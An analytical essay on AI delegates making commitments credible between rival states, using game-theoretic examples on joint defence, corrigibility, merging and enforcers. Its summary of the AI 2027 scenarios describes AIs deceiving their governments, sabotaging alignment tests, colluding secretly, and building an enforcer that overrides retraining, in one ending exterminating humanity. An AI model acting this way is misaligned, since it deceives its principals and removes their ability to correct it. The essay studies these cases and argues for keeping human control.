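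A developer that supplies both sides could do more than rely on its reputation. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of which AI to deploy as a game and ask how a platform could improve the result. They used existing data on how 13 language models bargained with each other. Allowing only models from Google's Gemini family raised the two sides' combined payoff by about 11%. But they had to exclude one outdated Gemini model, because including it created another equilibrium that was worse than having no restriction.

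Recommending particular pairs of models, with discounts if both sides followed the recommendation, raised the combined payoff by about 30%. The discounts cost about 10% of the original payoff. These models are old, and the study calculated principals' choices rather than observing them. A joint offer could still be useful to rivals. For example, a developer might supply cooperative delegates only in pairs, so that neither side would have one unless the other did. Rivals who could substitute their own models would still need a way to detect a swap.

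### A fixed rule of honesty

Perhaps a developer could make a smaller change to the delegate, letting each AI pursue its own principal's aims but training every copy to make only promises it intends to keep, and to keep them. The rule would have to apply to every user's AI, because a rival could not rely on an AI's honesty if the AI's principal might have bought a version without the rule.

Such a rule would work in the k = 0.3 game. Each delegate offers to join if the other makes the same promise. Both principals want this exchange, because joining together is worth 2.8 and abstaining together is worth 1.4. When it is time to join, each principal would gain another 0.2 by breaking the promise, but the delegates keep it. They depart from their principals' wishes only then, whereas a delegate with a k of 0 might also concede too much when dividing the gains.

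The rule need not require delegates to answer every question. A government could more easily accept an AI that keeps its word than one that reveals the worst terms the government would accept. Some principals might pay extra for an AI with a reputation for keeping promises, as clients do for cooperative lawyers. Others might prefer one that can bluff, if they can hide which kind they have.

An honest delegate can also mislead a rival without knowing it. B could tell its AI that B's forces will join the defence, let it pass this on in good faith, and then order the forces to stay at home. The rule would bind B only if the delegate controlled those forces, or could at least check B's real plans. Even then, B might keep the right to shut it down.

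### Other ways to bind an AI

Leskelä surveys the mechanisms that AI systems might use to make commitments credible. She looks for ones that can express many kinds of promise, don't depend on a particular AI design, and impose burdens smaller than the benefits of cooperation. None of the mechanisms she considers clearly meets all three requirements.

Leskelä suggests that people could turn out to be better than AIs at trusting each other, even if AIs can read each other's code or weights, because people share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living in groups. Separately trained AIs may have little in common. Advanced systems might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to read, but an inspection could still miss something that an AI had arranged in the outside world beforehand.

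A much more capable AI could also check whether other AIs intend to keep their promises, but nobody knows how much more capable it would have to be. Scientists are far more intelligent than a worm with 302 neurons, yet they still can't fully explain its behaviour. Running such an arbitrator might also cost more than the agreements were worth, at least after the AIs had made the most valuable ones.

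AIs could instead vouch for each other. If A's AI trusts C's because they share components, and C's AI trusts B's because of past dealings, C's AI can act as a link between A's and B's. Leskelä doubts that enough of these links would exist in practice. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, add that a mediator that certifies what software an agent is running could be bribed to misreport it, and no single agent could prove that the mediator had cheated.

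Sun and colleagues, most of whom work for blockchain organisations, recommend more research on cryptographic commitments that don't rely on a trusted mediator. One type of cryptographic proof can show that an AI ran the agreed model. In 2023, producing these proofs made a model the size of GPT-2 run 10 to 20 times slower, and current models are far larger. Such a proof also wouldn't show whether the model would keep a promise in a new situation.

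Simple machines are easier to trust. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch a nuclear counterattack in response to sensor readings, with very little human involvement. An enemy that knew about it would not have to wonder whether Soviet leaders would retaliate. But a machine like this can't represent a complicated agreement or recognise a situation its designers did not foresee. Leskelä notes that unexpected weather has contributed to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons.

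An AI might also value keeping promises for its own sake. This would make its promises credible only if others could confirm that it had this value, perhaps from how its developer trained it.

She has a similar objection to strategic delegation. If the delegate is as complicated as its principal, its new aims may be just as hard to verify as the principal's. The rivals could train a delegate for a single negotiation and let each other watch. But carrying out the agreement probably requires a more general AI whose aims are harder to check.

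### Safe Pareto improvements

Delegates with altered aims could also limit the damage when rivals fail to agree. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study "safe" Pareto improvements, in which the principals change their delegates' instructions so that both sides do at least as well as they would have otherwise. The principals don't need to predict what the delegates will do.

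Suppose A's and B's delegates both want control of a data centre captured from the rogue system. Each can claim it or yield.

| | B claims | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A claims | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| A yields | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

If both claim it, they fight and each side gets 0. Each delegate wants to claim if it expects the other to yield, and to yield if it expects the other to claim. The principals can't tell in advance what will happen.

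They might agree to close the data centre instead of fighting if both delegates claim it. Suppose closing it is worth 1.5 to each side. On its own, this agreement could backfire. Claiming is now better whether the other delegate claims (1.5 instead of 1) or yields (4 instead of 2), so both always claim and each side gets 1.5. If the sides had previously managed to have one of them yield, the agreement would reduce their combined payoff from 5 to 3.

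The principals can avoid this by also telling their delegates to choose as though a double claim still led to a fight worth 0. The delegates then make the same choices as before. Where these would have led to a fight, each side now gets 1.5 instead of 0, and every other outcome stays the same. Both sides gain equally, so even principals who mind each other's gains will accept the change if k is below 1.

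The delegates now act on a payoff that their principals know to be false. If B secretly tells its delegate the truth, that delegate will always claim. Leskelä reports that Oesterheld and Conitzer recognise this problem, and that the commitment to the modified incentives must already be credible. Principals who use this method therefore still have to check the delegates' instructions, even though they no longer have to predict the delegates' choices.

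### Credible threats

A device that makes promises credible can do the same for threats. In Fearon's $100 example, war is worth $30 to each state. Suppose A publicly appoints a delegate that will go to war unless A gets $65. A faithful delegate for B will accept the remaining $35 because it is better than war, so A gets $15 more than it would from an equal split. But if B appoints the same kind of delegate, their demands add up to $130, so the states go to war and each gets $30.

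Each state therefore wants to commit first. Sun and colleagues point to experiments in which one AI agent learned to propose contracts that gave it almost all the gains from cooperation. They expect deployed agents to compete for this position, perhaps by flooding the network so that a mediator can't receive the others' commitments. Faster AIs could make such a race harder for their principals to stop.

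Leskelä nevertheless thinks that AIs will find it easier to verify cooperative promises than threats. Many ways of proving an intention require work from both sides, such as examining an AI or paying for an arbitrator. Someone who expects to benefit from a promise has an incentive to do this work, while the target of a threat has an incentive to refuse, because it has less reason to give in to a threat it doesn't believe. Similarly, a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. The main exception is a simple automatic device, which needs no help from the target and suits destructive threats better than complicated agreements.

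Rivals in a joint defence may lose some of this protection. If B has already agreed to inspect A's delegate as part of the pact, B can't easily avoid learning that the delegate will also carry out a threat. A might even agree to the inspection for that reason. Limiting inspectors to agreed questions about the pact would reduce this risk.

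## Promises the principal can revoke, and enforcers built jointly

A delegate's promise or threat is credible only if its principal can't change its orders later, and a corrigible AI's principal always can. Safety researchers want principals to have this power so that people can correct an AI's mistakes, but it also lets B's leaders cancel their AI's promise to join the common defence after A has committed itself. A can therefore rely on the promise only if it expects B's leaders to still want to keep it when the time comes.

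### The risk of a recall

Suppose B's AI will certainly join unless B's leaders recall it, that is, order it to stop after A has begun to rely on it. In the joint-defence game with k = 0, A's trust threshold is 2/3, so A should join only if the chance of a recall is at most 1/3. At k = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.78, so the chance of a recall must be at most 0.22.

A joint defence could also last a long time, and B's leaders might change their minds at any point. The last column of the table assumes the chance of a recall is the same every month for a year, and a recall always leaves A with the payoff from joining alone.

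| Value of k | Highest acceptable chance of a recall | Highest acceptable chance per month, over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 2.1% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 1/4 | None | None |

Whether B's leaders would want a recall also depends on k. At k = 0, they would want one only if they lost confidence in A, the stakes changed, or a new government came in with other aims. Above k = 1/4, they do better by abandoning a partner that keeps its word, so A should expect a recall even if B's AI made its promise in good faith.

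The danger is greatest for a side that gives up something it cannot recover in return for a promise the other side can break. The forum essay *Law-Following AI 3* mentions Ukraine, which surrendered its post-Soviet nuclear arsenal in exchange for security assurances that Russia later violated. Ukraine could not take its weapons back, just as A could not take back what B had learned from A's records.

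Corrigibility doesn't make B's promises less credible. If B could bind itself in some other way, such as through a law its own courts would enforce, it could leave the work to a corrigible AI without giving A more to fear. But on the hopeful view, AI delegates can make their principals' promises more credible, and a delegate can't do this by promising if its principal can redirect it at will.

### Merging two AIs

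In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Wei Dai argues that AIs will probably be able to coordinate far more easily than people, and on a larger scale. Two AIs might do this by merging into a single agent that combines their goals, which would leave no promises between them to break.

Dai sees a conflict between corrigibility and an AI's ability to coordinate with others by merging with them. An AI that can't coordinate with others will probably be less competitive, so developers who want a safe AI to stay competitive have to preserve that ability. But if people can shut down or change an AI and its successors, that AI seemingly can't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or isn't corrigible in the same way.

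The difficulty is who controls the merged AI. If only A can redirect it, B has handed its resources to A. If either side can redirect it alone, whoever gives the last order is in charge. If neither can, the AI is no longer corrigible. The two sides could require joint agreement to redirect it, but then neither has the control it had over its own AI.

The usual proposal is to add the two AIs' goals together. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much an agent wants it. If U_A and U_B are the two AIs' utility functions, the merged AI maximises

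wU_A + (1 − w)U_B,

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on A's goals. Suppose A and B own a data centre jointly and have three plans for using it.

| Plan | Value to A | Value to B | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Share | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Favour B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The merged AI shares the data centre for any w between 1/3 and about 0.64. Above that, it chooses the plan that favours A. So A and B still have to bargain, but over w. They also have to agree on units, because doubling all of A's numbers has the same effect as giving A more weight.

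For some prizes, a tiny change in the weight can determine who gets everything. If A and B each want as much of Fearon's $100 as possible, every division gives the same weighted sum at w = 0.5, but at w = 0.51 A gets all $100. One suggestion is to bargain over a lottery that picks the weight. An even lottery gives each side $50 on average, though one of them ends up with nothing.

Merging could overcome a strong concern for relative gains. If both sides have the same k and the weights are equal, the sum is (1 − k)/2 times the two sides' total payoff, so for any k below 1 the merged AI maximizes that total. At k = 1/2, two separate AIs would both abstain from the joint defence, but a merged AI would have both sides join. This requires fairly even weights, because at the same k, a merged AI with w above 2/3 would treat any gain by B as a loss.

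All this assumes that each AI has a utility function somebody can find. One reader of Dai's post objected that an advanced AI's goals may be encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. The reply was that the AIs might only need to isolate the parts of each network that encode its goals and combine the outputs of those parts. They would probably still have to look inside the networks to decide how to weight the outputs. Current AIs can't merge like this, so the argument is about systems that nobody has built.

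Merging faithful AIs is also difficult because their principals' wishes can change. If the merged AI keeps following A's current wishes, A can gain by exaggerating them. If it follows only the wishes A had on the day of the merger, A can no longer change what the AI pursues.

### Knowing who would win

Readers of the post also disagreed about what AIs would have to do better than people to prevent war. One suggested that war happens only if the two sides lack common knowledge of who would win, so AIs would fight less if they were better at establishing that knowledge.

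The reply was that the two sides must also enforce any settlement they reach. Suppose both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die and let A take over B on any number but 10. But if A lost the roll, it could go to war anyway, which would raise its overall chance of taking over B from 0.9 to 0.99. B might agree to be taken over in return for compensation, but A could then seize the compensation as well.

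The two positions correspond to Fearon's two explanations of war, private information and commitment problems, and we don't need to choose between them. But the example exaggerates the need for enforcement, because the die gives everything to one side. If the rivals could divide the prize, A might take 90% and leave B 10%. A would then have no reason to attack, since war would win it the same 90% on average and cost $1 trillion.

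Enforcement becomes necessary if the prize is indivisible, or if the deal itself changes who would win a war. A joint defence could easily change who would win, because each side gives the other access to its systems.

### An enforcer that outranks later orders

One proposed solution is for the rivals' AIs to build, in stages, a third AI that enforces the agreement and that neither principal can redirect.

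1. The two AIs agree on the terms and on a design for the enforcer, including what counts as a breach and what it may do about one.
2. They build it at a site that both sides monitor, and each AI checks the other's work for hidden instructions.
3. Both sides transfer computers and other resources to it gradually, so that neither has to hand over everything first.
4. They shut down the AIs that it replaces, or leave them too weak to resist it.

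Each side gives up the power to break its promise in exchange for assurance that its rival has done the same. But each also gives up the power to correct the enforcer if the two sides have designed it badly.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes such an enforcer, Consensus-1, which appears in both of the scenario's endings. In the "slowdown" ending, an American company called OpenBrain replaces a misaligned AI with a series of safer ones. The last of these, Safer-4, serves its American principals, while the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, only pretends to serve China.

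At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if China gives them access to the weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then propose tests that China can run itself. China has older models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, and the talks make no progress.

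In July, DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and offers to betray the country in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs don't trust each other at all, so they design a third, Consensus-1, to hold them both to a treaty. Its commitment to enforcing the treaty overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries start replacing their old chips at a pace that should let them finish at about the same time.

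The countries don't have to find every old chip. Once a large majority of chips on both sides run the new AI, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat the AI running on most of its own chips.

China's leaders think they have signed a fair peace treaty, but the published treaty is a decoy. Safer-4 reports its whole conversation with DeepCent-2 to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells China only about the decoy. Around 2030, China's own AI systems sabotage the government's efforts to suppress protests, and a coup overthrows it. The enforcer has kept the bargain between the AIs that built it at the expense of the Chinese government, one of their principals.

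In the "race" ending, neither the American nor the Chinese AI is faithful to its principal. The two AIs present Consensus-1 as a system whose goal is for both countries to flourish, but it inherits their distorted goals and wipes out humanity in 2030. So neither ending shows two intent-aligned AIs reconciling their principals. In a published variation that comes closer, the United States and China respond to a rogue AI's escape by jointly building Consensus-1 with both governments' aims in mind.

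These stories help explain why both makers have to be faithful, though they can't establish whether such a machine would work. If both are faithful, a hidden clause that hurts B has to get past B's AI, which is looking for such clauses. If B's AI is unfaithful, B has only its human experts, who may not understand the design at all.

An enforcer can police fixed shares of resources without combining anyone's goals. A reader's comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* describes a version of Consensus-1 that would stop one AI from using more than 25% of the resources in space and another from using more than 50%, and would leave people to distribute the rest.

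Two AIs might also bind themselves by becoming dependent on each other. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an American AI and a Chinese one, both misaligned, carry out something like a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs work together throughout the Chinese company's operations. Two American companies also merge in this scenario, and the smaller one's shareholders receive 40% of the merged company. Real shareholders could ask a court to protect such a stake, but no court can bind both of two rival states.

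### Handing over the computers

The gradual transfer is dangerous even if both AIs are faithful. Suppose each side has 100 units of computing power, as a crude measure of its strength in a conflict. If A breaks the agreement when the enforcer runs 40% of each side's computers, A has 60 units left against B's 100 and the 40 A has already handed over.

The calculation changes if one side starts out much stronger, as in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. Suppose A has 500 units to B's 100. If A breaks the agreement after handing 30% of its computers to the enforcer, it has 350 units against 250 for B and the enforcer combined. By this measure, A could expect to win until the enforcer ran 40% of A's computers, when each side would have 300 units. A stronger rival should therefore hand over a large share before the weaker one hands over anything.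 That would be hard to justify at home, and a principal that cares about relative gains would be especially reluctant.

### Weaker devices

Rivals who don't want an enforcer they can't correct could restrict recalls without abolishing them, for example by sharing the right to withdraw. B could redirect its AI on matters the pact covers only if A agreed, and A would need B's agreement to redirect its own. Each AI would stay corrigible, but only to both principals acting together. B could still defect by cutting the power to its own data centre or by using a different AI. An error could also do a lot of damage, because A might refuse to let B correct a fault that benefited A.

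It would help to treat stopping an AI differently from redirecting it. A has good reason to want B to be able to stop a malfunctioning AI, since that AI could threaten A too. But A fears having to fight alone, so the rivals could install a switch that lets either side stop both AIs at once.

In the joint-defence game with k = 0, using the switch would leave each side with 2, so B could no longer leave A with 0 by withdrawing. Even at k = 0.3, B would not want to use it against a partner that was keeping its word, because joint defence is worth 2.8 to B and a joint stop only 1.4. But either side could still cheat if it found a way round the switch, and B would still know A's secrets after a stop. The rogue system might also learn to trigger the switch. A false alarm during the fight would deprive both sides of the benefit of joint defence.

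A limited-purpose delegate would make binding promises about only one task, such as sending an agreed set of records every day for a month. B could not redirect its delegate during the task but would keep control of everything else. An AI that completes a purchase makes a similar commitment that lasts only seconds. B could still defect by other means, for example by keeping its forces at home while its delegate sent every record.

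An error could do only as much damage as the delegate's task allowed, but the delegate could not achieve much either. The rivals could get further by dividing a large exchange into small ones. If they spread A's possible loss of 2 evenly over 20 exchanges, A would lose only 0.1 if B cheated on one of them. But they could not divide up a decision to cut off the rogue system's electricity.

A notice period would require B to warn A before withdrawing, say 30 days ahead. A could use the time to protect itself. If this raised A's payoff from 0 to 1.5 when B withdrew, A's trust threshold at k = 0 would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. A could then join even if the chance of B withdrawing were 2/3.

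B could defect by leaving without notice, or by using the 30 days to prepare an attack. And if B's AI went wrong, B would have to let it run for another 30 days, a long time for a system that acts in seconds. The pact could allow an exception for emergencies, but then B could declare an emergency whenever it wanted to leave.

Posted collateral is property that B forfeits if it breaks its promise. A neutral country or a simple machine with fixed rules could hold it. At k = 1/2, B gains 1 by abandoning A (3 instead of 2), so the threat of destroying collateral worth 1 would remove the temptation. If A received the collateral instead, 2/3 would be enough, because B would mind A's gain as well as its own loss. In this case, concern for relative gains reduces the collateral needed, although it usually makes cooperation harder.

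B would still defect if it thought it could eliminate A for good, since it would then hardly care about the collateral. A might also accuse B falsely to collect the collateral, or the holder might keep it. But B's loss from a mistake is limited. If the holder had a 5% chance of wrongly giving A the 2/3, B would expect to lose 0.05, far less than the 1 it gains from the joint defence. This makes collateral attractive to rivals who worry more about errors than about a surprise attack.

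### The case for keeping human control

A reliable enforcer would make promises firmer than any of these devices could, but the rivals may still be right to refuse one. Suppose it guaranteed a joint defence, so that each side got 4 instead of 2. Suppose there were also a probability e of a fault that nobody could correct and that left each side 100 worse off than if both had abstained. Building the enforcer would be worth the risk only if

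2(1 − e) ≥ 100e,

so e could be at most about 2%. If people could correct the fault after each side had lost 2, e could be as high as 1/2. The 100 is invented, but a fault in an AI that controlled most of two countries' computers could well be catastrophic.

Developers still find serious faults late. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after its internal tests, an option nobody would have with the enforcer Consensus-1 once it ran most of the chips. The rivals could let an international court correct the enforcer, but they would have to agree on the judges, and whoever controlled the court would also control the enforcer.

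People might also lose the protection of ordinary law. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep that peace. If he is right, principals who allowed their AIs to merge could not count on the law to protect them afterwards.

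But caution also carries a risk, as Dai's argument about competitiveness implies. If other AIs can merge and corrigible ones can't, a cautious state may face a coalition it can't join. How soon this happens depends on how quickly AIs get better at coordinating. If they improve gradually, governments will have time to see what binding commitments can achieve before deciding how much control to give up for them. If they improve suddenly, governments might have to decide without that knowledge.

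The *AI 2027* team now recommends a more cautious course than either of that scenario's endings, neither of which it presented as a recommendation. *AI 2040: Plan A* has the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway self-improvement by AI, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast episode about it. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of alignment work during which the whole process stays reversible.

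Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the two countries would still have to trust a great deal, including each other's declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. The plan aims to go from immature prototypes to accounting for about 99% of the world's AI computing power in about three years. The objection is even stronger against an enforcer like Consensus-1, because a state that stopped trusting the inspectors could leave a reversible agreement but not one whose enforcer ignored its orders.

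Governments have so far shown more interest in keeping people in charge. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed, in a non-binding statement, that a human being and not an AI should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the two countries' AI dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical practices on problems such as cyber threats and unreliable systems, and not become an arms-control negotiation. Such an exchange needs no binding promise, because a warning about a fault is useful even if the sender never sends another. A joint defence needs a stronger commitment, because A has to commit its forces before it knows whether B's leaders will let their AI keep its promise.
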